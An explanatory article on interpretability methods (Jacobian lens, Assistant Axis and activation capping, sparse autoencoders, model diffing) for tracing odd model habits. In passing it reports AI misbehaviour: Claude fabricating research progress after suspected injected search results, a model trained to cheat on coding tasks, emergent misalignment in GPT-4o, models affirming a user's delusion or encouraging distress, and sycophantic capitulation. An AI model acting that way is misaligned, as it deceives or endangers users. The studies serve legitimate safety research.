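The most useful case for an investigator may be one in which Claude Opus 4.5 searched the web for interpretability research and a testing program returned invented results alleging misconduct by Anthropic. Claude ignored the results and reported made-up progress in interpretability instead. When applied to the search results, the lens gave "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model had taken them for an attempt to manipulate it. The transcript alone looks like ordinary fabrication, and Nanda writes that this explanation would not have occurred to him on a first reading.

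### What survives without J-space

To find out what J-space contributes, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at every token across a band of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was already about to write, to avoid just blocking its answers. Sonnet 4.5 still judged the sentiment of a text, answered multiple-choice questions and found answers in a passage about as well as before. Its accuracy on questions like the one about the spider fell to nearly zero with the widest band. Its translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Its performance on arithmetic problems fell much less when it could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to keep them in J-space.

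In a narrower experiment, the researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in J-space. When asked which language the passage was in, Claude answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The lens had shown "Spanish" in all three tasks, including the continuation, where replacing it had no effect.

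A lens reading of "English" or "Russian" would therefore be weak evidence about why a model answered in that language. Lens readings may also be weak evidence about why a model gives bedtime advice. If "get some rest" is a well-practised phrase that no longer depends on any judgement about the user, it may bypass J-space altogether.

### The comparison with a global workspace

The title of the paper by Gurnee and colleagues refers to global workspace theory, a theory of human consciousness. According to this theory, specialised systems in the brain work mostly unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when a shared workspace makes it available to all of them. J-space resembles such a workspace. The model can report what is in J-space, use it in many different tasks and, to some extent, change it on request. J-space also has unusually strong connections to the rest of the network, in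 some places about a hundred times stronger than those of ordinary patterns, according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026).

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the brain version of the theory, call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research" but list several differences between the brain and the model. The brain keeps information in its workspace by passing signals around in loops, whereas a language model's layers run in one direction. The model also lacks a body and a lasting memory of its own past. In their first draft, they also objected that nobody had shown that information enters J-space suddenly and completely, as it does in the brain's workspace. The Anthropic team then fed the model blends of two country names. Activations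 in early layers followed the proportions of the blend, but from about layer 38 they settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as partial support.

Whether any of this bears on experience depends on a philosophical disagreement. Dehaene and Naccache expect the question of what experience feels like to disappear once science has explained how the brain processes conscious information. In the same collection, four philosophers and researchers led by Patrick Butlin treat it as a separate question. They regard J-space as the most significant evidence of consciousness that this kind of research has found in language models, but are very uncertain whether the models experience anything. Gurnee and colleagues take no position. An investigator can also use the lens without taking one, because the words it produces don't depend on which side is right.

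### Choosing the layer and the token

In Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise before about layer 38 on the scale of 0 to 100. After about layer 92, it mainly gives the next word of the reply, which the investigator already knows. The useful readings lie between these layers, and the boundaries have to be measured again for any other model. Reading several layers within this band can show the order of the model's steps. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens gave 21 first, 42 some layers later and 49 near the end.

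The best token to read is often earlier than the one just before the odd words. Models tend to gather information about a sentence at its punctuation, and some reactions appear before the user's message ends. For Claude's bedtime remarks, good places to start would be the end of the user's last message, the marker that opens the reply and the last token before "get some rest". Each reading needs a comparison with one from the same place in a similar conversation where Claude made no such remark.

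Without such comparisons, investigators can easily find whatever they are looking for. Reading ten words at each of 25 layers for 1,000 tokens produces 250,000 words, and "tired" may well be among them by chance. Investigators should choose the words and positions before looking, or check a striking word on new samples, as they would a promising prompt edit.

Gurnee and colleagues used this approach on a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks when other researchers trained it. On 40 ordinary coding requests, they counted how often words from a fixed list, including "fake", "trick" and "secretly", appeared in the lens readings. The words almost never appeared for a normal version of the model. For the cheating model, the count was highest when the researchers forced the reply to begin with "I" and lower when they averaged over the first twenty tokens of a reply it wrote freely, so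 a real signal can look weak when it is read at the wrong token.

### Where a lens reading can mislead

The Jacobian lens has directions only for single tokens. "Blackmail" takes more than one token in Claude's vocabulary, so the lens gives "black" and the investigator has to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues built an extension with directions for about 12,700 whole words. It gives "blackmail", but like the tuned lens, it sometimes gives the final answer too early. A larger vocabulary can also help. Qwen, a Chinese model, has single tokens for whole phrases, and Nanda's team found one meaning "what does it mean" in the readout for ambiguous lines of poetry.

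Even when every word in a list is correct, the list doesn't show how the words fit together. "Tired", "user" and "night" could mean that the user is tired tonight, or that the user asked about tiredness in night-shift workers. The words may also be less reliable in an unusual conversation, because $J_\ell$ describes the average effect of a very small change, and the later layers may process the activation quite differently. Some readings make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether these are noise or concepts without a single-word name. They also don't know whether the early layers hold nothing the model could put into words, or whether the lens fails there.

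Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. Nanda's team built a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 passages. It recovered hidden steps in multilingual prompts and prompts with typos, but not in poetry or arithmetic, perhaps because the model was weaker or the team had made mistakes. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* found that the Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering the next token in all 11 layers it compared. This result is less damaging than it sounds, because Gurnee and colleagues didn't design their lens to predict the next token and had also found it the worst of the three at doing so.

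Nanda expects many false positives and recommends using the lens early in an investigation to suggest explanations to test with other methods. He notes that the lens did much worse on language switching when Anthropic gave it to an automated investigator, which fits the Spanish experiment.

The lens can also describe in words a direction that researchers have found by another method. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compares a direction with the lens direction for every token and lists the closest and most opposed words. If researchers had labelled a direction as concern about the user, but its closest words were "goodbye" and "finally", they would have good reason to doubt the label.

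## Measuring a conversation along known directions

A lens is useful when investigators don't yet know what to look for. If they already suspect, for example, that Claude acts less like an assistant and more like a friend as a chat goes on, they can build a direction in its activations that represents this change and measure every reply along it.

### Building a direction from contrasting replies

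The usual method is to record activations from replies that show a trait and from replies that don't, average each set, and subtract one average from the other. Suppose a model answers two questions twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once under instructions to act as a close friend, and that its activations have three numbers:

| | As an assistant | As a friend | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
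| Question A | (7, 1, 4) | (2, 1, 1) | (5, 0, 3) |
| Question B | (3, 3, 6) | (0, 3, 3) | (3, 0, 3) |
| Average | (5, 2, 5) | (1, 2, 2) | (4, 0, 3) |

The average difference, (4, 0, 3), has a length of 5, so dividing by 5 gives the direction (0.8, 0, 0.6). The average assistant activation has a projection of 7 along this direction, and the average friend activation has a projection of 2. For a new reply with the activation (3, 8, 2), the projection is 2.4 + 0 + 1.2 = 3.6, which is closer to the friend average.

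The second number depends on the question, not the role. It cancels out here because the model answered the same questions in both roles. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that subtracting within pairs cancels whatever the two members share.

### Mean differences and trained probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that also yields a direction. Instead of subtracting averages, a training procedure adjusts a vector $w$ and a constant $b$ until

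$$P(\text{assistant}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

is close to 1 for the assistant activations and close to 0 for the others. The vector $w$ is the probe's direction.

Both methods need labelled examples. A probe generally needs more of them to give a stable direction, because it has thousands of weights and many different settings can separate a small sample equally well. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) built each direction twice, from separate halves of its topics, and compared the two versions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For English text in four models, the similarity was 0.46 to 0.79 for mean differences and only 0.14 to 0.37 for probes. The comparison somewhat favours mean differences, because the paper chose the layers where those agreed best.

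An unstable direction can still detect a concept well. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared mean differences and probes in two Gemma models, using the same 144 labelled examples per concept for several hundred concepts. Both methods detected the concepts in new text almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.942 for mean differences and 0.940 for probes. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, so the activations added little on these texts. The methods differed more when used to steer the model to write about a concept. On a scale from 0 to 2, mean differences scored 0.239 and probes 0.098, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894.

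*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes one reason why a probe can detect a concept without finding the direction that represents it. Suppose the assistant role shifts activations by (4, 0, 3), but the third number also varies for unrelated reasons. A probe can separate the examples better by relying mostly on the first number, but its direction then differs from the one in which the role shifts activations. The mean difference is usually the better choice for an investigator who wants to change activations as well as measure them.

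### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) uses mean differences to study persona drift in three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Persona drift occurs when a chatbot slips out of the helpful character that post-training gave it.

The researchers started with 275 roles, including editor, jester, oracle and ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role. A separate language model judged whether each reply played the role, and the researchers discarded those that didn't. They averaged the middle-layer activations over all the tokens of the remaining replies to get a vector for each role. Each model also answered the same questions in its default character. The Assistant Axis is the average activation from those default replies minus the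 average of the vectors for roles the model had fully played, so a high reading means the model is close to its default character.

Lu and colleagues also searched for the direction along which the role vectors differed most, without specifying a contrast. In all three models, roles such as evaluator and reviewer were at one end of this direction, and bard and ghost were at the other. The default assistant was close to the first end, and the direction had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the Assistant Axis at the middle layer. The Assistant Axis therefore matches a prominent distinction in the models, at least among the roles on the list.

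Rebuilding the axis takes much less data than the original work used. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* rebuilt it for Qwen from 30 roles and 50 questions, and the result had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published version.

### Which conversations move a model along the axis

To measure drift, Lu and colleagues had three other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. Coding conversations stayed near the assistant end. Writing conversations mostly did too, although Gemma drifted in some, probably because users asked for particular creative voices. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved all three tested models well away from the assistant end, and philosophy moved Llama the most.

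The models' readings varied with the user message that came before. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept them high, near the assistant end. Low readings followed emotional disclosures, requests to write in a specific voice, demands to describe what being an AI feels like, and pressure on the model to reflect on itself, such as "You're still hedging, still performing the 'I'm constrained by my training' routine".

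Lu and colleagues turned about 15,000 user messages per model into vectors that represent their meaning, and tested how well a linear formula could predict the next reply's position from the latest message alone. The message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in position, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. They conclude that a model's position depends mostly on what the user has just said, and much less on where the model was before. If so, "drift" is a slightly misleading name, because the model may be responding afresh to each message while the messages become more emotional or philosophical.

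The regression can't show how much the conversation history affects the reading, because the latest message also contains clues about the kind of conversation it comes from. A more direct test would be to send a late message as the first message of a new conversation. If the reading is as low as it was in the original conversation, the history contributed little. The same test would work for Claude's bedtime remarks.

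People who use chatbots for work often have conversations longer than fifteen turns. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured drift using only the models' replies, in coding sessions that included one of 1,242 turns. Drift was common across the 23 models tested but varied greatly between them. The stability that Lu and colleagues found in coding may therefore not hold in much longer sessions.

### Activation capping

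Lu and colleagues put Qwen into each of the 275 roles for one turn and then asked it harmful questions. Its replies were more often harmful after a low reading, but the relationship was only moderate. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

Stronger evidence comes from changing the activations. Activation capping leaves an activation alone if its reading is above a threshold $\tau$, and otherwise raises the reading to $\tau$. If $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, the rule is

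$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

In the three-number example, the activation (3, 8, 2) has a reading of 3.6. If the threshold is 5, that is 1.4 too low, so capping adds 1.4 × (0.8, 0, 0.6) and gives (4.12, 8, 2.84), which has a reading of 5. The second number stays the same. In the real models, the threshold was close to the average reading of an ordinary assistant reply. The researchers had to cap several layers at once, 8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama.

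Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent on prompts that told the model to play a harmful character, though Anthropic's summary of the research gives "roughly 50%". Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence stayed about the same overall. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold by comparing many settings on these same tests, so the effect on new prompts could be smaller.

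They also took a few simulated conversations that had gone wrong without any such prompt and replayed the same user messages with capping. In one of the original conversations, a user came to believe they were awakening Qwen's consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen replied, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, Llama encouraged a distressed user who wanted to leave the world behind. With capping, Qwen gave measured answers about AI consciousness, and Llama recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people.

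Both runs used the same user messages, so the difference in the replies came from the change along the axis. This is good evidence that the axis affects the behaviour, but weaker evidence that drift caused the original replies, because pushing a model towards its assistant character might make its replies more careful whatever their original cause.

### Separating a trait from topic and style

Therapy-like conversations differ from coding conversations in subject and tone as well as in the character the model adopts. A direction can reflect any of these differences if the examples used to build it differ in the same way. Suppose the assistant replies in the earlier example had all been about code, and this had raised their second number to an average of 14. The mean difference would be (4, 12, 3), with a length of 13. The average assistant reply would have a reading of 15.6 and the average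 friend reply 2.6. A friendly reply about code, with the activation (1, 14, 2), would have a reading of 13.7, and the investigator would mistake it for an ordinary assistant reply. Directions meant to measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested can fail in the same way, since tests often look different from real conversations.

One control is to keep the reply fixed. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, generated each reply once and then recorded its activations twice, after a system prompt describing a reckless speaker and after one describing a cautious speaker. Because the reply was identical, its wording, length and subject couldn't explain any difference in activations. The wording of the system prompts still could, since it affects the reply's activations through attention, so Nadaf built similar contrasts for style and topic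 and measured how much the resulting patterns overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. The persona pattern overlapped with style at 0.182 and with topic at 0.097, while persona patterns from four different subject areas overlapped with one another at 0.513. In the one model he tested, persona was mostly, but not completely, separate from style.

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, combined several other controls when looking for a direction for giving in when a user wrongly disputes a correct answer. They compared activations only within questions where the model sometimes gave in and sometimes didn't, so the direction couldn't just separate hard questions from easy ones. They tested each question with a direction built from the others, so the direction couldn't succeed by memorising particular questions. They shuffled the labels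 within each question to see how well a direction would do by chance. Finally, they used the same procedure to find a direction for whether the user had objected at all. That direction worked perfectly in all eight models, so a failure to find the one for giving in was unlikely to come from a fault in the method.

Only the three largest models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, had a direction that passed the controls, with AUROCs from 0.710 to 0.778. Removing the direction reduced the rate of giving in by about a quarter in Qwen2.5-7B, but had no detectable effect in Llama-3.1-8B, where it had only just passed. So these controls can rule out several false explanations of a reading, but they don't show that the model uses what the direction measures.

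### Moving a direction to a new kind of conversation

A direction may give wrong readings on text unlike the examples used to build it. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* rebuilt the Assistant Axis for Qwen in 30 languages other than English. Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili. Two separately built English axes had a similarity of 0.969, and two Swahili axes 0.886, so random variation explains little of the difference between languages. In all 30 languages, the model's ordinary replies fell below the English threshold for capping. If a model suddenly answers an English question in another language, a drop along the English axis may therefore reflect only the change of language.

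*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that activation probes also struggle with long inputs and with conversations of many turns, which are where users tend to notice drift. When a probe fails, the activations may still contain the information it was trained to detect. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that when probes for whether an answer was correct failed on new kinds of task, probes trained on those tasks could still detect correctness. Further training of the model can also make an existing probe less accurate. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used a probe's score to train a model not to cheat. In some versions of the training, the original probe became much worse at detecting cheating, but a newly fitted one worked.

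An investigator should therefore check a direction on labelled examples that come from the same version of the model and resemble the odd conversation, and rebuild the direction if it fails. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) describes a stricter check that weakens or reverses the link between the trait and its usual setting. For the friend direction, this would mean testing it on friendly replies about code and businesslike replies about insomnia.

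### Traits that nobody thought to contrast

Even a direction that passes these checks measures only the version of a trait that its examples contained. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examined the replies used to build a direction for sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. Few of the replies contained emotional validation, partly because the prompts seldom drew it out. Validation is the kind of sycophancy one would expect in a therapy-like chat, so a low reading there could mean that the direction had missed it. Likewise, the friend direction won't explain "get some rest" if the phrase has nothing to do with friendliness. An investigator would have to think of the right contrast before measuring anything.

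## Breaking activations into features and comparing the model before and after training

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that finds directions without anyone having to choose a contrast. Researchers train it on many activations from one layer of a model. It learns a long list of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation by adding a few of them together. An investigator can then see which features were active during an odd reply or became more active after a stage of training.

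### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation $x$ and gives every feature a strength, which for most features is zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to make a copy of the activation, $\hat{x}$:

$$z = f(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}) \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

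Here $z$ is the list of strengths, and $f$ turns low values into zero. The columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are the feature directions. Training adjusts both tables and both constants to make this loss as small as possible on average:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term of the SAE's training loss is the squared difference between the activation and its copy. The second term is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by a constant, λ, and it penalizes the use of many features at once. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the copy less accurate. Some versions limit the number of active features directly instead.

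The sparsity term helps with overlapping concepts, such as "the conversation is ending" (0, 0.6, 0.8) and "late at night" (0.6, 0.8, 0) in the earlier example. The activation (0, 3, 4) gave readings of 5 and 2.4 along these directions. An SAE with these two features could use those readings as strengths, but the copy would be (1.44, 4.92, 4), with a squared error of 5.76 and strengths that add up to 7.4. With strengths of 5 and 0, the error is zero and the total is 5. Training favours this second solution, so only "the conversation is ending" is active.

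Real SAEs are much larger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 features for Gemma 2 2B, whose activation vectors have 2,304 numbers. Between 80 and 320 features were active at a time, depending on the setting.

### Where a feature's label comes from

Training produces numbered features without names. To label one, researchers run the model on a large collection of text, find the passages where the feature is most active, and ask a person or a language model what those passages have in common. They often also apply the logit lens to the feature's direction to see which words it makes more likely.

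Another language model can score the label. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used a test called fuzzing. The scoring model sees the label and some passages with certain tokens marked, and must pick out the passages where the marked tokens activate the feature.

A label can pass this test and still mislead an investigator, because it describes the texts that activate the feature, not the feature's effect on replies. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) gives an example from an OpenAI model. GPT-5 described one feature's most activating texts as "long-form political argumentation". When the researchers steered with the feature, the replies became "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary", and the words closest to its direction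 included "outrage" and "screaming". They named it the "provocative" feature, but someone who had read only GPT-5's description might have dismissed it as irrelevant to a conversation that wasn't about politics.

The passages that activate a feature most strongly may be unlike the conversation under investigation, where the feature may be only weakly active and for a different reason. Before relying on the feature's label, an investigator should read some passages where it is as weakly active as in that conversation, and steer with it.

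### How OpenAI investigated emergent misalignment

Some odd habits appear at a known point, such as a new release or a round of fine-tuning. An investigator who has the model from before and after that point can run both versions on the same text and look only at what changed in their activations. This excludes much of what the model represents about the text, because it will be the same in both versions.

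In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used this approach at OpenAI to explain emergent misalignment, an effect that Jan Betley and colleagues had discovered. Fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang and colleagues produced the same effect by training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank. Training on good advice didn't have this effect.

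The researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations. To find the features behind the change, they first ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions likely to draw out misaligned answers. They then ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen and kept 1,000 candidates.

They then tested whether these features could cause the behaviour. They added each feature's direction to the original GPT-4o's activations while it answered the questions, and another model graded the replies. To avoid counting gibberish, they kept the steering weak enough that no more than 10 per cent of replies were incoherent. They selected the ten features that most strongly made GPT-4o misaligned. Subtracting the same directions from the fine-tuned models' activations made those models less misaligned.

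The most powerful of the ten was a "toxic persona" feature. It responded most strongly to texts that were mostly toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and steering with it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. It was also active on jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, especially those that have the model play a role. Several of the other features were related to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice and sarcastic characters in fiction. Another had the unhelpful label "misc. fiction/narration".

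Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had learned these characters from its pretraining text. Making the model more like one of them is an easy way to make bad car advice more likely, but such a character also gives bad advice on other subjects. The reasoning model o3-mini provides some independent support, since it sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning after reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers.

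The toxic persona feature also served as an early warning, because it was noticeably more active in models for which only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples were bad, even though those models gave no misaligned answers in the test. Among the models examined, the change in this one feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case. They already knew what the behaviour was, could produce it at will and could grade it automatically. The fine-tuning was also short and narrow, so misalignment was likely to be among the biggest changes. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100 when they measured activations only on the fine-tuning examples, without the 44 questions, but the steering step still required a behaviour to grade.

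*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), a later project, started with the 200 features that had risen most and the 200 that had fallen most in each subject area. Researchers then picked from these by hand, prioritising those with labels about harmful content, manipulation, mockery and similar themes. This leaves far fewer features to test by steering, but it favours features that fit what the researchers already suspect. They might well have skipped "misc. fiction/narration", one of the ten features that could make GPT-4o misaligned.

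### Ranking features by their effect on the reply

The features that change most aren't necessarily the ones that cause the behaviour. Wang and colleagues ranked their features by how much their activations had risen, and the toxic persona feature came 10th. None of the nine features above it made the final ten, and six of those ten ranked below 100, so steering with only the top 100 would have missed them.

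Dupre la Tour and Mossing wanted a ranking that looked for causes from the start and needed only one model. Their method, attribution, estimates what would happen to the probability of a reply if a feature returned to its usual level. If $L$ is the loss for the reply (the negative logarithm of its probability), $g$ is the rate at which $L$ changes with the activation $a$, $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over many texts, and $d$ is the feature's direction, the estimate at one token is

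$$\Delta L \approx -(g \cdot d)\,\big((a - \bar{a}) \cdot d\big)$$

Suppose a feature's reading is 4 above average and each unit lowers the loss by 0.2. Its estimated attribution is 0.8, so returning the feature to its average would cut the reply's probability to about 45 per cent of what it was ($e^{-0.8}$). A second feature that is 20 above average but has no effect on the loss would rank first by activation, with an attribution of zero.

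The researchers took prompts that the model sometimes answered well and sometimes badly, and calculated the attributions for both kinds of reply. Subtracting one from the other removes effects that the two replies share, such as those of features that help the model write about the subject. The calculation takes little enough computing to cover about two million features, but it assumes that the loss changes at a steady rate between a feature's actual activation and its average. The researchers therefore checked the top 100 features by steering with them.

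They tried this on a model fine-tuned to give wrong health information, and on another that sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. In both cases, ranking features by attribution put more that could change the behaviour in the top 100 than ranking by change in activation did. The "provocative" feature came first for both models. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53 per cent and unwanted validation by 40 per cent, so two habits that look quite different in transcripts may share a cause.

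This method would suit Claude's bedtime remarks. Anthropic could sample many replies to the same message, pair replies that contain a remark with replies that don't, and look for features that make the remark more likely. Anthropic wouldn't need an older version of Claude that lacks the habit.

### What narrow training leaves behind on unrelated text

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can change a model's activations even on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed this without a sparse autoencoder in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and recorded the middle-layer activations for the first five tokens of each. At each position, they subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences across samples.

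The Activation Difference Lens takes the average difference between the activations of the original and fine-tuned models and turns it into words in two ways. One is the logit lens. The other is Patchscope, which inserts the difference into a simple word-repetition prompt and records which word the model produces. The method also adds the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary requests. One fine-tuned model had developed a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers. For this model, Patchscope produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the difference was added during a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model's answer included an offer of "a cozy cat coffee".

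Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 deliberately altered models, including some with false beliefs and some with emergent misalignment. They gave the results to an automated investigator based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had learned. With five chances to question the original and altered models, it identified the general subject or aim of the training for 91 per cent of the altered models. An investigator that could only chat with the models succeeded for 39 per cent, even with fifty chances. The difference was larger for identifying specific details. The chat-only investigator did well on models trained to play a word-guessing game, because their replies discussed the game openly.

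### Whether altered models are easier to read

These results probably exaggerate how well the method would work on an ordinary model. If every fine-tuning example is about cake, a model can improve its predictions by representing cake all the time, including at the start of a text about something else. To test this explanation, Minder and colleagues took the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the average difference and replaced it with the original model's value. All three models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Two of them, Qwen and Llama, also became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the constant signal were a form of overfitting. Replacing activations along almost any direction disrupted the third model, Gemma, so its result on ordinary text is hard to interpret.

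Mixing unrelated text into the training made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts of fine-tuning and unrelated data, the automated investigator's average grade was no longer higher than the level for identifying the general subject. Some models also learned the intended false facts less well, so weaker training may explain part of the reduction in the traces. The researchers also found little or no trace when they compared models before and after broad chat training, which is closer to how a developer makes an assistant.

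Researchers often test methods for reading activations on deliberately altered models because they already know what the training changed. A method that identifies the general subject or aim of the training in 91 per cent of such tests could still fail to explain a habit that emerged from months of varied post-training. The same caution applies to the studies of emergent misalignment, which also used narrow fine-tuning.

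### Changes during the training of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 compares several versions of the model saved during ordinary post-training. The researchers ran these versions on training tasks and evaluations, then inspected the SAE features whose activations had risen or fallen most. Because this method looks for changes where they are likely to matter, it may find some that a comparison on the first five tokens of unrelated text would miss.

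Most of the reported changes matched what the training was meant to do. Features for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active on tests of whether the model admits it doesn't know an answer. Features for scepticism about supernatural claims became more active on tests of sycophancy, in which users often make unsupported claims. Features for AI in science fiction became less active on tests that tempt the model to misbehave, which may mean it associated these tests with science fiction less than before. The researchers selected the more notable and interpretable examples by hand, so the reported changes aren't a representative sample.

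One change with no obvious purpose was a rise in a feature for spiritual and metaphysical content across a wide range of evaluations. Yet in about 2,400 automated test conversations, Opus 4.6 scored lower than Opus 4.5 for unprompted prayers, mantras and proclamations about the cosmos. These findings don't strictly conflict, because the feature was compared with earlier versions of Opus 4.6, not with Opus 4.5. The feature may also respond to something broader than its label, such as a reflective tone. Steering with the feature would be the obvious next test, but Anthropic doesn't report doing this.

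### Doubts about SAE features

A good label score does not by itself show that an SAE has found something the model learned. Heap and colleagues replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting models. In many settings, especially with larger models, the labels scored about as well as those for the trained models.

A likely reason is that even a random network gives related activations to repeated uses of the same token. A feature that is active only on the word "goblin" is easy to label, even if the model has learned nothing about goblins. When the researchers gave a token a new random starting vector each time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance. Features in the random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every layer, whereas those in the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. So the trained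 models' features reflected learning that the label scores didn't measure.

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs find every feature. They created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some active much more often than others. Four types of SAE each reproduced 71 per cent of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. Real activations may have more structure than these random mixtures, but an SAE may still have no feature for the concept behind a rare habit. The absence of a relevant feature is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't represent the concept.

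The researchers also trained SAEs on real models while keeping some parts of each SAE at or near random values. These SAEs scored almost as well as normal ones on standard tests, with 0.87 against 0.90 for how well the labels fitted and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to a model.

An SAE's copy of an activation also leaves things out. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), Bushnaq estimated that replacing one layer's activations with the copy usually made a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. SAEs may have improved since then, but an investigator should still check how much of a particular activation the copy misses.

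These objections apply less to the persona features because the evidence for them comes from steering. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also compared their features with random ones from the same SAE, and many of theirs had effects well outside the range of the random ones. A direction can be worth investigating even if its label is poor and the SAE has missed thousands of others.

### The case for single neurons

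Some researchers now argue that investigators can read the model's own neurons instead of using SAEs. A neuron is one of the intermediate numbers that an MLP computes. When it is active, it adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's value. Researchers had largely given up on neurons because many seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation could be traced through about as few neurons as SAE features.

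In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons in an older model interpretable. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models. He calls the 90 per cent figure preliminary, and it depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

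In November, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) published more exact measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied the experts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which are alternative MLPs, of which the model uses a few for each token. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the experts, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. A judge given only a neuron's description could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. When they switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from its description, they undid 73 per cent of the repairable damage.

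*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's Fellows programme, looks at what a neuron adds as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to questions about two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel. The answers are "John the Ripper" and "John", and in both cases the neuron adds "John". Its automatic label, based on the texts that activate it, doesn't mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

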